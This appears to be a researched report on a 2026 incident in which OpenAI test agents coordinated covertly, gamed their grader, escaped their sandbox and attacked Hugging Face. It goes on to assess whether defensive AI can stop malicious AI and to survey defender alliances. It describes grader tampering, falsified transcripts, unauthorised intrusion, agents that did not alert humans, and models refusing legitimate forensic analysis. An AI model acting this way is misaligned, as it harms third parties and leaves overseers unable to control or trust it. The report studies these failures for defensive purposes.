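Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have cheated by submitting the right one without breaking in. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. They spent days trying to get round this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI made no such check, and the agents would have passed if they had just submitted the flags.

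### How agents with separate tasks began to cooperate

OpenAI ran each agent in its own closed environment and did not intend them to communicate, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's downloads. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could create folders there and used a folder's name to ask for ideas. Other agents found the folder and answered in the same way. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

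On the morning of 9 July, an agent joined the board with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the main organiser of the search for a way to cheat. It assigned some agents to replace the practice targets with easier ones, others to falsify transcripts and others to tamper with the grading. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this organiser. But it sent only about a tenth of the board's assignments while it was active, so most of the work did not depend on it.

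The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could "own" a file, tell others to hold off on changing it, or veto a plan. In one case the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It announced a countdown and restored the file when no veto came. The owner later returned and thanked it.

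Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks so that the group could learn how the grading worked. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left. One volunteer was told to proceed only if it would accept "permadeath". Another tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, until a fellow agent argued that the result would "save hundreds". Many volunteers had less to lose because they had already seen their flag and expected the grader to disqualify them.

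Nobody told the agents to cooperate, but OpenAI's training had probably encouraged it. The company trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool, and it believes they continued to do so when the tool was missing. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the software store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI later discovered that training had rewarded improvised communication, and that the more serious kinds, such as sharing data the agents should not have shared, rose sharply during one training run. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages, but the research model had already trained while the messages were in the store.

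### From the message board to Hugging Face

The board's founder had noticed that Hugging Face hosted records of another model's attempts at a similar test, CyberGym, but viewing them required the owner's approval. By then, agents had used a previously unknown flaw in the software store to escape the test environment onto the public internet. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed, and posted them on the board.

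Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their own data, including passwords. Another agent did the same and published instructions, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join. By the afternoon, the agents could run commands on the servers. The participants included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board.

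According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 server processes and copied four private code collections. They also gained administrator-level control of parts of the system. Hugging Face later said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, and that no other models or datasets were affected (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

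The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One summed up its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Another recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher from a hijacked account to ask for access to a dataset, a veto stopped it on the grounds that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). The veto was made under the name 38148c, which was also the name of the agent that had supplied the stolen logins.

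Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. Others reported problems to the message board instead.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Hugging Face says the names and files of the five datasets suggest a connection to the challenges and solutions of ExploitGym and CyberGym. Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the grader worked, because many already believed their tasks had no honest solution. In an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30.

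These accounts overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how the grader treated it. Hugging Face could see which files the agents took, but the agents' reasons appeared only in transcripts held by OpenAI. METR's explanation is therefore better supported, although the investigators did not have time to check the 100 classifications carefully. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face also replaced its stronger wording about answer keys with a more cautious statement about apparent connections. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

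### What this means for a coalition of defensive agents

This case offers some encouragement to anyone who wants defensive agents to work together. The agents needed no special software to cooperate, only a place they could all read and write. One agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others within hours, and defenders would like warnings about new attacks to spread as fast.

However, nearly all these agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks, which may be why they often understood one another's cryptic messages immediately. Agents from rival companies, built on different models and protecting different systems, might find it much harder to understand each other. It is also unclear how much the cooperation achieved. The group did things that a single agent probably could not have, but by 13 July it had not found a general way to fool the grader, and it wasted effort on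 duplicated work and false theories.

A defensive coalition would also need to know who its members are. Anyone who could write to the store could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages, but one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A hostile agent in a coalition run this way could direct defenders against a harmless machine.

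More seriously, the agents accepted the group's approval in place of a human's. One announced a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. A coalition of defensive agents could make the same mistake while disconnecting a hospital's servers. Its members would need a reliable way to reach a person with the power to stop all of them at once.

Adding a supervising agent may not be enough. When GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the transcripts, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. It played down one agent's attempt to insert malicious code into Hugging Face's software, and a second analysis suggested that approval on the message board made the attempt less worrying.

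### How Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected several signals that together pointed to a break-in. Staff then closed the flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords. On 13 July they shut the agents out and asked Modal, a cloud company, to cut off a customer's hijacked system that the agents had been using as a base.

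The attack weakened at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what. Hugging Face then removed the remaining agents, but the case does not show whether it could have held off the whole group.

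The attack also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the earlier alerts were too slow.

### Why American models would not help

Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days and did not send the stolen passwords in the log outside its systems.

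OpenAI had turned off the agents' filters for its own test. It says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' work as dangerous. At the time, Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using an open-weight model or a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed. It complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while safeguards blocked Hugging Face's own investigation.

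The refusals were frustrating, but a safeguard that checks only the request can't easily distinguish a defender from an attacker. GTG-1002's operators had got Claude's help by posing as defenders, so exempting anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would also help attackers like them.

Checking who is asking is a better solution. OpenAI's filters also hindered Wijk and colleagues when they tried to study the attack with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI knew who they were and gave them a version without those filters, and they call this access crucial to their work. Some AI companies now offer less restricted models to defenders they have vetted, but defenders who apply only after a break-in may lose valuable time.

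Hugging Face does not want developers to abandon their safeguards. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that defenders who plan to rely on a commercial model should first try it on real malicious material. Hugging Face's solution will not suit the many small companies that lack the hardware to run GLM-5.2.

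### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these logins after the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

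Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

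OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how important the agents' messages were.

### What remains in dispute

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had faked a command or its result. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated grader but very little about deceiving people. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs. If not, the two statements conflict, and METR supports its own with specific examples.

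OpenAI also describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is hard to accept, because OpenAI's own report shows that agents had been leaving one another messages since May and had taken over the software store in June. OpenAI argues more convincingly that its public products are safer than its test set-up. In early experiments, ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions could make OpenAI's models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. This is more reassuring about ordinary users than about operators who write their own scaffold and leave those instructions out.

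The companies agree that nobody intended the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, although his company had already reported the break-in to law enforcement. Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped.

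### Other tests that reached real systems

Other organisations' AI agents also went beyond the limits of their tests in 2026. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached real systems during tests, according to the blog onyxdigital, whose author drafted the article with Claude. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that a malicious package from one model ran on 15 systems. AISI's test agents had also strayed outside their exercise. OpenAI says that incident and another involving Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards. None of these cases is known to have involved hundreds of agents attacking the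 same target.

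## The argument that good AI will stop bad AI

Hugging Face used language models to spot the break-in of July 2026 and another model to work out what the intruders had done. Some researchers and executives expect a similar defence against malicious agents in general, in which better-equipped good AI systems detect whatever a bad one tries, block it or repair the damage. The idea predates language-model agents. At a conference in San Francisco in 2007, a speaker called on governments and security companies to develop detectors and countermeasures against dangerous machine minds, according to an abstract published by IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technology. The speaker wanted them to build on the networks that already responded to computer viruses.

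### A single guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed putting one AI system in charge. His "AI nanny" would be about as much smarter than people as people are than apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems, control a large force of robots and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, by which time humanity would have had time to learn how to build that AI well.

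Goertzel argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, and that people will become less able to watch for this themselves. The FBI has warned about a free AI agent program that lets unskilled people attack several targets at once, which supports his point about small groups.

He also assumed that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could keep improving itself and remain friendly. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this, suggesting that making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly AI. One of Goertzel's own replies to critics supports them. Asked what would happen if the nanny misunderstood its goals, he answered that one goal would be to stay open to that possibility, but conceded that it might misunderstand that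 goal too. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, the nanny cannot give researchers time for the hard research, because its builders would have to finish most of that research first.

### Many defenders

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that if someone built a badly behaved AI, there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. Two months later, he argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI would improve gradually, many groups would work on it, and discoveries would spread quickly, so no rogue system would ever be far ahead. He gave the example of a hostile government building an AI to manipulate American voters. He said it would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would filter out its messages like spam.

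Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay quoted by TIME that if everyone had similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power could "check bad actors with less compute". In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he called the balance of power "the foundation of safety". Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, reports that he wants people, businesses, governments and several competing AI systems to check one another. He rejects anything like Goertzel's nanny, writing that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence" (quoted in Griffin and Wagner, *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*).

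Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, is much more worried about rogue AI than LeCun is. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) calls for strict regulation and proposes defensive AI as a "Plan B" in case regulation fails. Non-profit laboratories in several democracies would develop the defences, mostly with public money but independently of any government. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

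The laboratories would share their work with one another but keep much of it, including the most useful discoveries, secret from everyone else. Bengio expects rogue AIs to be built from the latest published research, so unpublished advances would give the defenders an advantage. If one laboratory accidentally produced a rogue AI, that AI would face several others at least as capable. LeCun also expects rogue systems to meet capable opponents, but he wants discoveries to spread as widely as possible.

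### Defenders for particular systems

Two later proposals don't depend on superhuman AI. In *To defend against malicious AI*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Nouri (2025) asks the United States to build a "digital immune system". US policy had relied on denying rivals advanced chips and on developers' safeguards. Nouri wants to add specialised models that learn a particular system's normal behaviour and react when something looks wrong, as banks already do with card payments. A model in a power station could notice an abnormal voltage before equipment broke, and one in a laboratory that makes DNA to order could stop a request containing a toxin gene. Because small utilities, schools and local governments could not set up and run these defences alone, he recommends public support and tested tools that are easy to install.

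This is the easiest version of the argument to believe, because the defender can succeed without being cleverer than the attacker, as long as it has better information about its own power station.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that monitoring is not enough. A list of vulnerabilities does not show which ones an attacker could exploit or how the attack would unfold, so they want researchers to train agents to attack realistic copies of real systems. This would happen in audited cyber ranges cut off from the internet, with the tightest restrictions on access to the most capable agents. The researchers would turn successful attacks into patches and tests. They would also use the records to train separate agents that can detect, diagnose and repair but not attack, and only these agents would be released from the ranges.

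### The assumptions they share

Apart from Goertzel's nanny, which is meant to overpower everyone, these proposals share an argument. Defenders have more money, people and computing power than attackers, and can get the best models first. They can detect, repair and contain as fast as attackers can break in and spread, and their own agents will go on doing what the defenders want. If all this is true, malicious agents will be a nuisance but will seldom get far.

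The proposals don't all depend equally on each assumption. Nouri's doesn't require defenders to have the best model, for example, and Zuckerberg's 2024 argument works even if everyone has the same one. But each proposal depends on most of the assumptions, and the cases so far give reasons to doubt all of them.

### More resources, but more to protect

Together, governments and large companies have far more computing power than criminals, but they also have far more to protect. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being left open to attack. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the organisation would have to make each system about a hundred times less likely to be open.

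In reality the chances are correlated, because many systems run the same software and have the same maintainers. For a given average chance, this makes it less likely that at least one system is open, but when one is open, many others probably are too. An open system need not be a disaster if an attacker can't use it to reach anything important. The organisation can therefore gain more by putting barriers between its systems than by trying to make each one perfect.

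An unreliable agent can still be profitable for an attacker. Zhuo and colleagues consider a criminal who wants money and doesn't care whose it is. If an attempt costs $168, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test, and a success brings in $50,000, the criminal breaks even when about one attempt in 300 succeeds. This is only an illustration, since the $50,000 is invented and AISI's agents started inside the network. Some people expected criminals to avoid unreliable agents, but Zhuo and colleagues replied that phishing kits had also been unreliable at first and had spread anyway. The campaigns that Google and others found later in 2026 support their view.

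Some attackers have ample resources. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told TIME in response to Zuckerberg's essay that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". If Anthropic was right about who was behind GTG-1002, the attacker was a state with more computing power than almost any of its victims. LLMjacking also weakens Zuckerberg's argument, because criminals who lack computing power can steal it.

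### What happens when both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how this balance changes as both sides invest more, though people often discuss it as a fixed property of a technology. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

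A small example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance p of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. The attacker's chance of success is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
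|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When neither side searches hard for flaws, the attacker usually finds none. When both search thoroughly, the attacker finds almost every flaw, but the defender has already fixed nearly all of them. The danger is greatest between these extremes. AI makes searching easier for everyone, so under this model it could cause a few bad years, followed by a period safer than before.

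This is the best theoretical reason for optimism, but it depends on conditions that real defenders often fail to meet. In the example, a flaw disappears everywhere as soon as the defender finds it, but in reality every owner has to install the patch. The example also has a fixed number of flaws, although programmers keep writing new code. It leaves out attacks on people, who can fall for a new trick even after many earlier ones have been exposed. Nobody knows where most software is on the curve now. A well-funded browser may be near the bottom of the table while a cheap television box that will never receive a patch is still near the top.

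### Getting the best models first

A head start is valuable because a new model might find flaws that older ones missed. Defenders who had the model for six months could repair many of those flaws before criminals had anything comparable. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of how long such a head start might last.

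A large software company can do a lot in that time, but a hospital with old equipment may not even install the patches. An attacker might also bypass the safeguards on a closed model, or use a stolen key, without waiting for an open-weight one.

LeCun's case depends on the good side staying ahead, but he also argues that no single rogue AI could get far ahead of everyone else because discoveries spread within months. Both can be true if the good side has a small lead that it constantly renews. Such a lead is much weaker protection than "smarter, good AIs" suggests, and it shrinks whenever developers publish discoveries faster than defenders can use them.

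Zuckerberg's letter has the same difficulty. According to Sunnetci, he proposed that governments and leading developers work together on flaws in critical infrastructure, but without delaying new models. Without a delay, the defenders' head start lasts only as long as the developer happens to take to release the model. On the day of the letter, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that can run agents on a home computer with one GPU. Two months later, Anthropic predicted that models of about that size would have the skills to copy themselves by the end of the year. The prediction doesn't show that Muse Glimmer has those skills, but wide access gives attackers the same models as everyone else.

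Zhuo and colleagues do not think developers could instead keep the dangerous abilities away from attackers for long. Removing examples of attacks from the training data does not stop a model from working out new ones. Further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse, and filters can miss an attack when the attacker splits it into small steps, as GTG-1002 did.

Restrictions can also delay defenders. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* reports that supporters of open-weight models saw the Hugging Face attack as the clearest evidence for their position, because the safeguards on commercial models had hindered the company's investigation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The two positions are compatible, because Hugging Face needed a model that would read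 its logs, and a developer could test such a model before releasing it.

### Whether defence can be fast enough

A defender doesn't always need to match an attacker's speed. Suppose each machine infected by a worm infects three others a day. If defenders remove the worm from a machine after 12 hours on average, each machine infects 1.5 others before then, and the infection grows. If they remove it after 6 hours, each machine infects 0.75 others, and the infection dies out. If 100 machines were infected at the start, the fifth round of infection would produce about 760 new cases with the slower removal and about 24 with the faster one.

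If removal takes 8 hours, each infected machine infects exactly one other before it is cleaned. A defender who cuts removal time from 12 hours to 11 therefore only slows the worm's spread, while one who cuts it from 9 to 7 makes the worm die out. Patching also reduces the number of new infections. If half of the machines that the worm tries are immune, each infected machine infects 0.75 others instead of 1.5, even though removal still takes 12 hours.

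The example assumes that vulnerable machines never run out and that cleaned machines stay clean. The Toronto worm was designed to reinfect cleaned machines, so removing it without fixing the flaw would achieve little. Real defenders also take much longer than 6 hours. The median organisation needs ten days to detect an intruder, and at three infections a day, each infected machine could infect 30 others in that time.

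AI could shorten those ten days considerably, but a fast automatic defence also makes mistakes quickly. Nouri's immune system would respond before people knew anything was wrong. Suppose it examines a million events a day at a power company, and ten of them belong to an attack. If it catches all ten but also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless events, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. If it cut off a machine at every alarm, it would disrupt the company more than many attackers could.

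Banks can tolerate this because a wrongly blocked card payment does little harm and the customer can call to fix it. Wrongly disconnecting a substation or a hospital ward could do far more harm and be harder to undo. Automatic responses therefore make most sense where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Elsewhere, a person will have to check first, which takes time.

Another problem with repair is that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, as exploit_agent did. An AI that writes patches faster will help owners who install them quickly, but the patches will also keep giving attackers clues for targeting those who don't.

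### Whether the defenders' own agents can be trusted

A defensive agent needs access to the systems it protects, so a hijacked one is unusually dangerous. Nouri wants developers to attack these agents in tests, check where their components come from, and design the surrounding systems so that no part is trusted automatically. The attack on Trivy showed that security tools can themselves be targets. The ambient-code project limited the risk from hijacking by not letting its AI reviewer change files.

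Agents can also go wrong without a hijacker. Bengio admits that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, and he does not want the defenders' systems to become rogue. He proposes having several laboratories, so that if one laboratory's AI fails, the others' AIs can oppose it. This works only if the AIs do not all fail together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and nearly all of them were copies of one model. Competing systems protect better if they come from different developers, but many developers train on similar data and copy one another's methods.

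The July attack is a particular problem for Zhuo and colleagues, who wrote five months earlier. OpenAI was doing much of what they recommend when its agents escaped. They also ask for strict isolation and a tamper-evident record of every action, though, and OpenAI's test environment fell short of that. The attack is therefore stronger evidence against carelessly run ranges than against all ranges. But if one of the richest AI companies could not contain its agents, it is hard to be confident that many universities and security firms would.

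People can also use defensive tools to attack, as they did with the security-testing program in the FBI's warning. Zhuo and colleagues reply that attackers will develop these abilities whatever defenders do, so refusing to study them leaves only the defenders ignorant. This is a good argument for doing the research but a weaker one for publishing the tools, which they do not argue for, since they want to keep the attacking agents in the range. Their separation of attack from repair is sensible but cannot be complete, because the two jobs involve so much of the same work.

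### Harm that a later defence cannot undo

LeCun compares AI safety to the development of jet engines, which engineers made extremely reliable over decades by finding and correcting faults. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was "ridiculous" to think a slight mistake would kill everyone. The comparison suits most of the damage agents have done so far. For example, Aqua Security could remove Trivy's faulty job, and Hugging Face could rebuild its servers.

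The argument does not work for irreversible harms, because a good AI that arrived afterwards would be too late, however intelligent it was. A company can replace stolen passwords but cannot make stolen medical records secret again, and no one can recall a virus that is already spreading between people. A 2023 survey of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors lists pandemics engineered with AI's help among the main dangers of malicious use. Bengio considers even a tiny chance of nuclear war, a potent biological weapon or human extinction unacceptable.

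The reply is that defensive AI can act before any harm is done. Nouri's laboratory model would refuse to make the dangerous DNA, so there would be nothing to undo. This partly answers the objection, but prevention has to work everywhere. If 1,000 laboratories each had a 0.1% chance of leaving their screening open, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%, as in the earlier example, and this time one failure might be enough. Bengio therefore reasonably keeps defensive AI as a backup and puts his main effort into making it less likely that anyone builds a rogue AI.

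### Who would control the police

LeCun's interviewer at TIME pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy a gun anywhere, although their police have a legal monopoly on force. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. His answer shows that a society can keep a police force without disarming everybody. But he also concedes that many people get hurt, and he doesn't mention that laws and courts limit what police may do, which is what makes them different from other armed groups.

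Goertzel was more open about the problem. He accepted that a nanny would require either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one group installing it without asking the rest. He disliked the idea but thought that, like government, it was an unpleasant necessity. The 200-year limit was meant to make it bearable, but nobody could enforce the limit against a system that controlled the world's robots. The abstract of a later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, mentions a nanny that would hold back more advanced AI forever.

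Zuckerberg's solution is to spread power widely, but his two arguments conflict. In 2024 he wanted large institutions to use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. In 2026, as Sunnetci reports, he wanted a balance of power "that favors individuals". An institution strong enough to stop any criminal on the internet could also overpower an ordinary person. Chaudhry expected the most authoritarian states to use open models such as Meta's Llama to strengthen their own rule. Meta also has a commercial reason to favor the argument that wide distribution is safe and that large computing companies provide the protection.

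In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio counts severe harm to human rights and democracy as a catastrophe, along with outcomes in which many people die. He also warns that licensing a few laboratories to build the most powerful AI could give too much power to whoever runs them. His proposed network of laboratories would spread control across several countries and add rules against using AI for dominance. But the laboratories would do much of their work in secret, which would make it harder for the public to find out whether they are keeping to the rules, and governments that pay for them may want something in return.

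Defenders who act only on their own systems largely avoid the problem. A power company that runs one of Nouri's models on its own network gains no control over anyone else's, and neither does a laboratory that attacks copies of real systems on an isolated test network. The problem arises when a defender wants to act on a stranger's machine, as it might have to if the owner of an infected television box doesn't know or care that the box is attacking a hospital.

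## Company alliances that arm defenders with AI

By late 2026, most organised AI defence was limited to systems that the defenders owned or software that anyone may inspect. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give approved organisations access to powerful models. The Open Secure AI Alliance, started by the chipmaker Nvidia, shares models and tools that anyone can download. In August, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter calling for collective cyber defence. All four are alliances of companies whose staff use AI agents, not groups of agents that patrol the internet together looking for hostile agents to stop.

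| | Who takes part | What they get | Money or credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April 2026) | About 200 organisations chosen by Anthropic | Claude Mythos models and tools for using them | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations |
| Daybreak (2026) | Defenders verified by OpenAI, in 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September | OpenAI's general models and specialised cyber models | $1 billion in credits, training and support over six months |
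| Open Secure AI Alliance (July 2026) | Member companies, though outsiders can use the tools | Open models, data and agent software | Contributions of software and models |
| Open letter (August 2026) | More than 100 signatories | A shared statement of priorities | None through the letter |

### What each alliance has done

Glasswing began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public because the company lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, from over 15 countries and industries such as power, water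 and healthcare. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

After a month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet-services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders can check little of the partners' total because Anthropic is withholding the details until users have installed the patches.

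CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's Daybreak programme as more open than Anthropic's, though access is still carefully restricted. Daybreak has two levels, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive jobs. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists security companies and consultancies, such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture, that can use the models on their customers' behalf. These partners keep control of the models, and their customers receive only the partners' services.

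The $1 billion is for organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source projects. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits to states and utilities after attacks on American water systems. State and utility staff used the credits to review code and settings, write patches and confirm that the patches worked, while the water systems kept running.

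OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits, for open-source projects that agree to take part. ITPro reported that these include the programming languages Go and Python. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 65 projects under review, 1,885 issues found and 661 patches written, of which the projects have accepted 458.

The Open Secure AI Alliance relies on openness instead of vetting. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reports 27 founding members, while StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* reports more than 35. Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Dell joined, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. Nvidia contributed open models, training data and a framework called NOOA. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says NOOA makes agents easier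 to test, trace and audit. By August the alliance had added more tools and a proposal for transparency guidelines, described in NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. These may be useful, but nobody can yet measure how many flaws they have helped repair.

The open letter of 27 August was broader and vaguer. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity among the signatories. They warned of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks became far more common. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they asked organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority for their leaders and to fix weaknesses in their software. They wanted governments to coordinate communication with industry.

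The membership lists overlap a good deal. Microsoft, Cisco, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation belong to both Glasswing and the Open Secure AI Alliance, and Cisco is also a Daybreak partner. Most large companies evidently want access to as many models as possible.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

An agent starts by reading a program's source code. In the set-up that Anthropic shares with some customers, Claude first maps the code and then starts helper agents to scan different parts of it. A helper might find that the program copies a visitor's text into a space too small to hold it. The agents then sort the findings and write reports.

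Someone has to confirm a suspected vulnerability, usually by making a test copy of the program fail. An agent can do this, write a patch, run the program's tests and check that the original attack no longer works. The program's maintainers then decide whether the flaw is real, whether the patch breaks anything else and when to release it. Finally, everyone who uses the program has to install the new version.

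Mythos Preview found a different kind of flaw in wolfSSL, a free library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. It showed that an attacker could use the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have released a patch, but because wolfSSL is built into other products, the makers of those products must also include the patch in an update, and the owners must install it.

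### What agents did in a controlled contest

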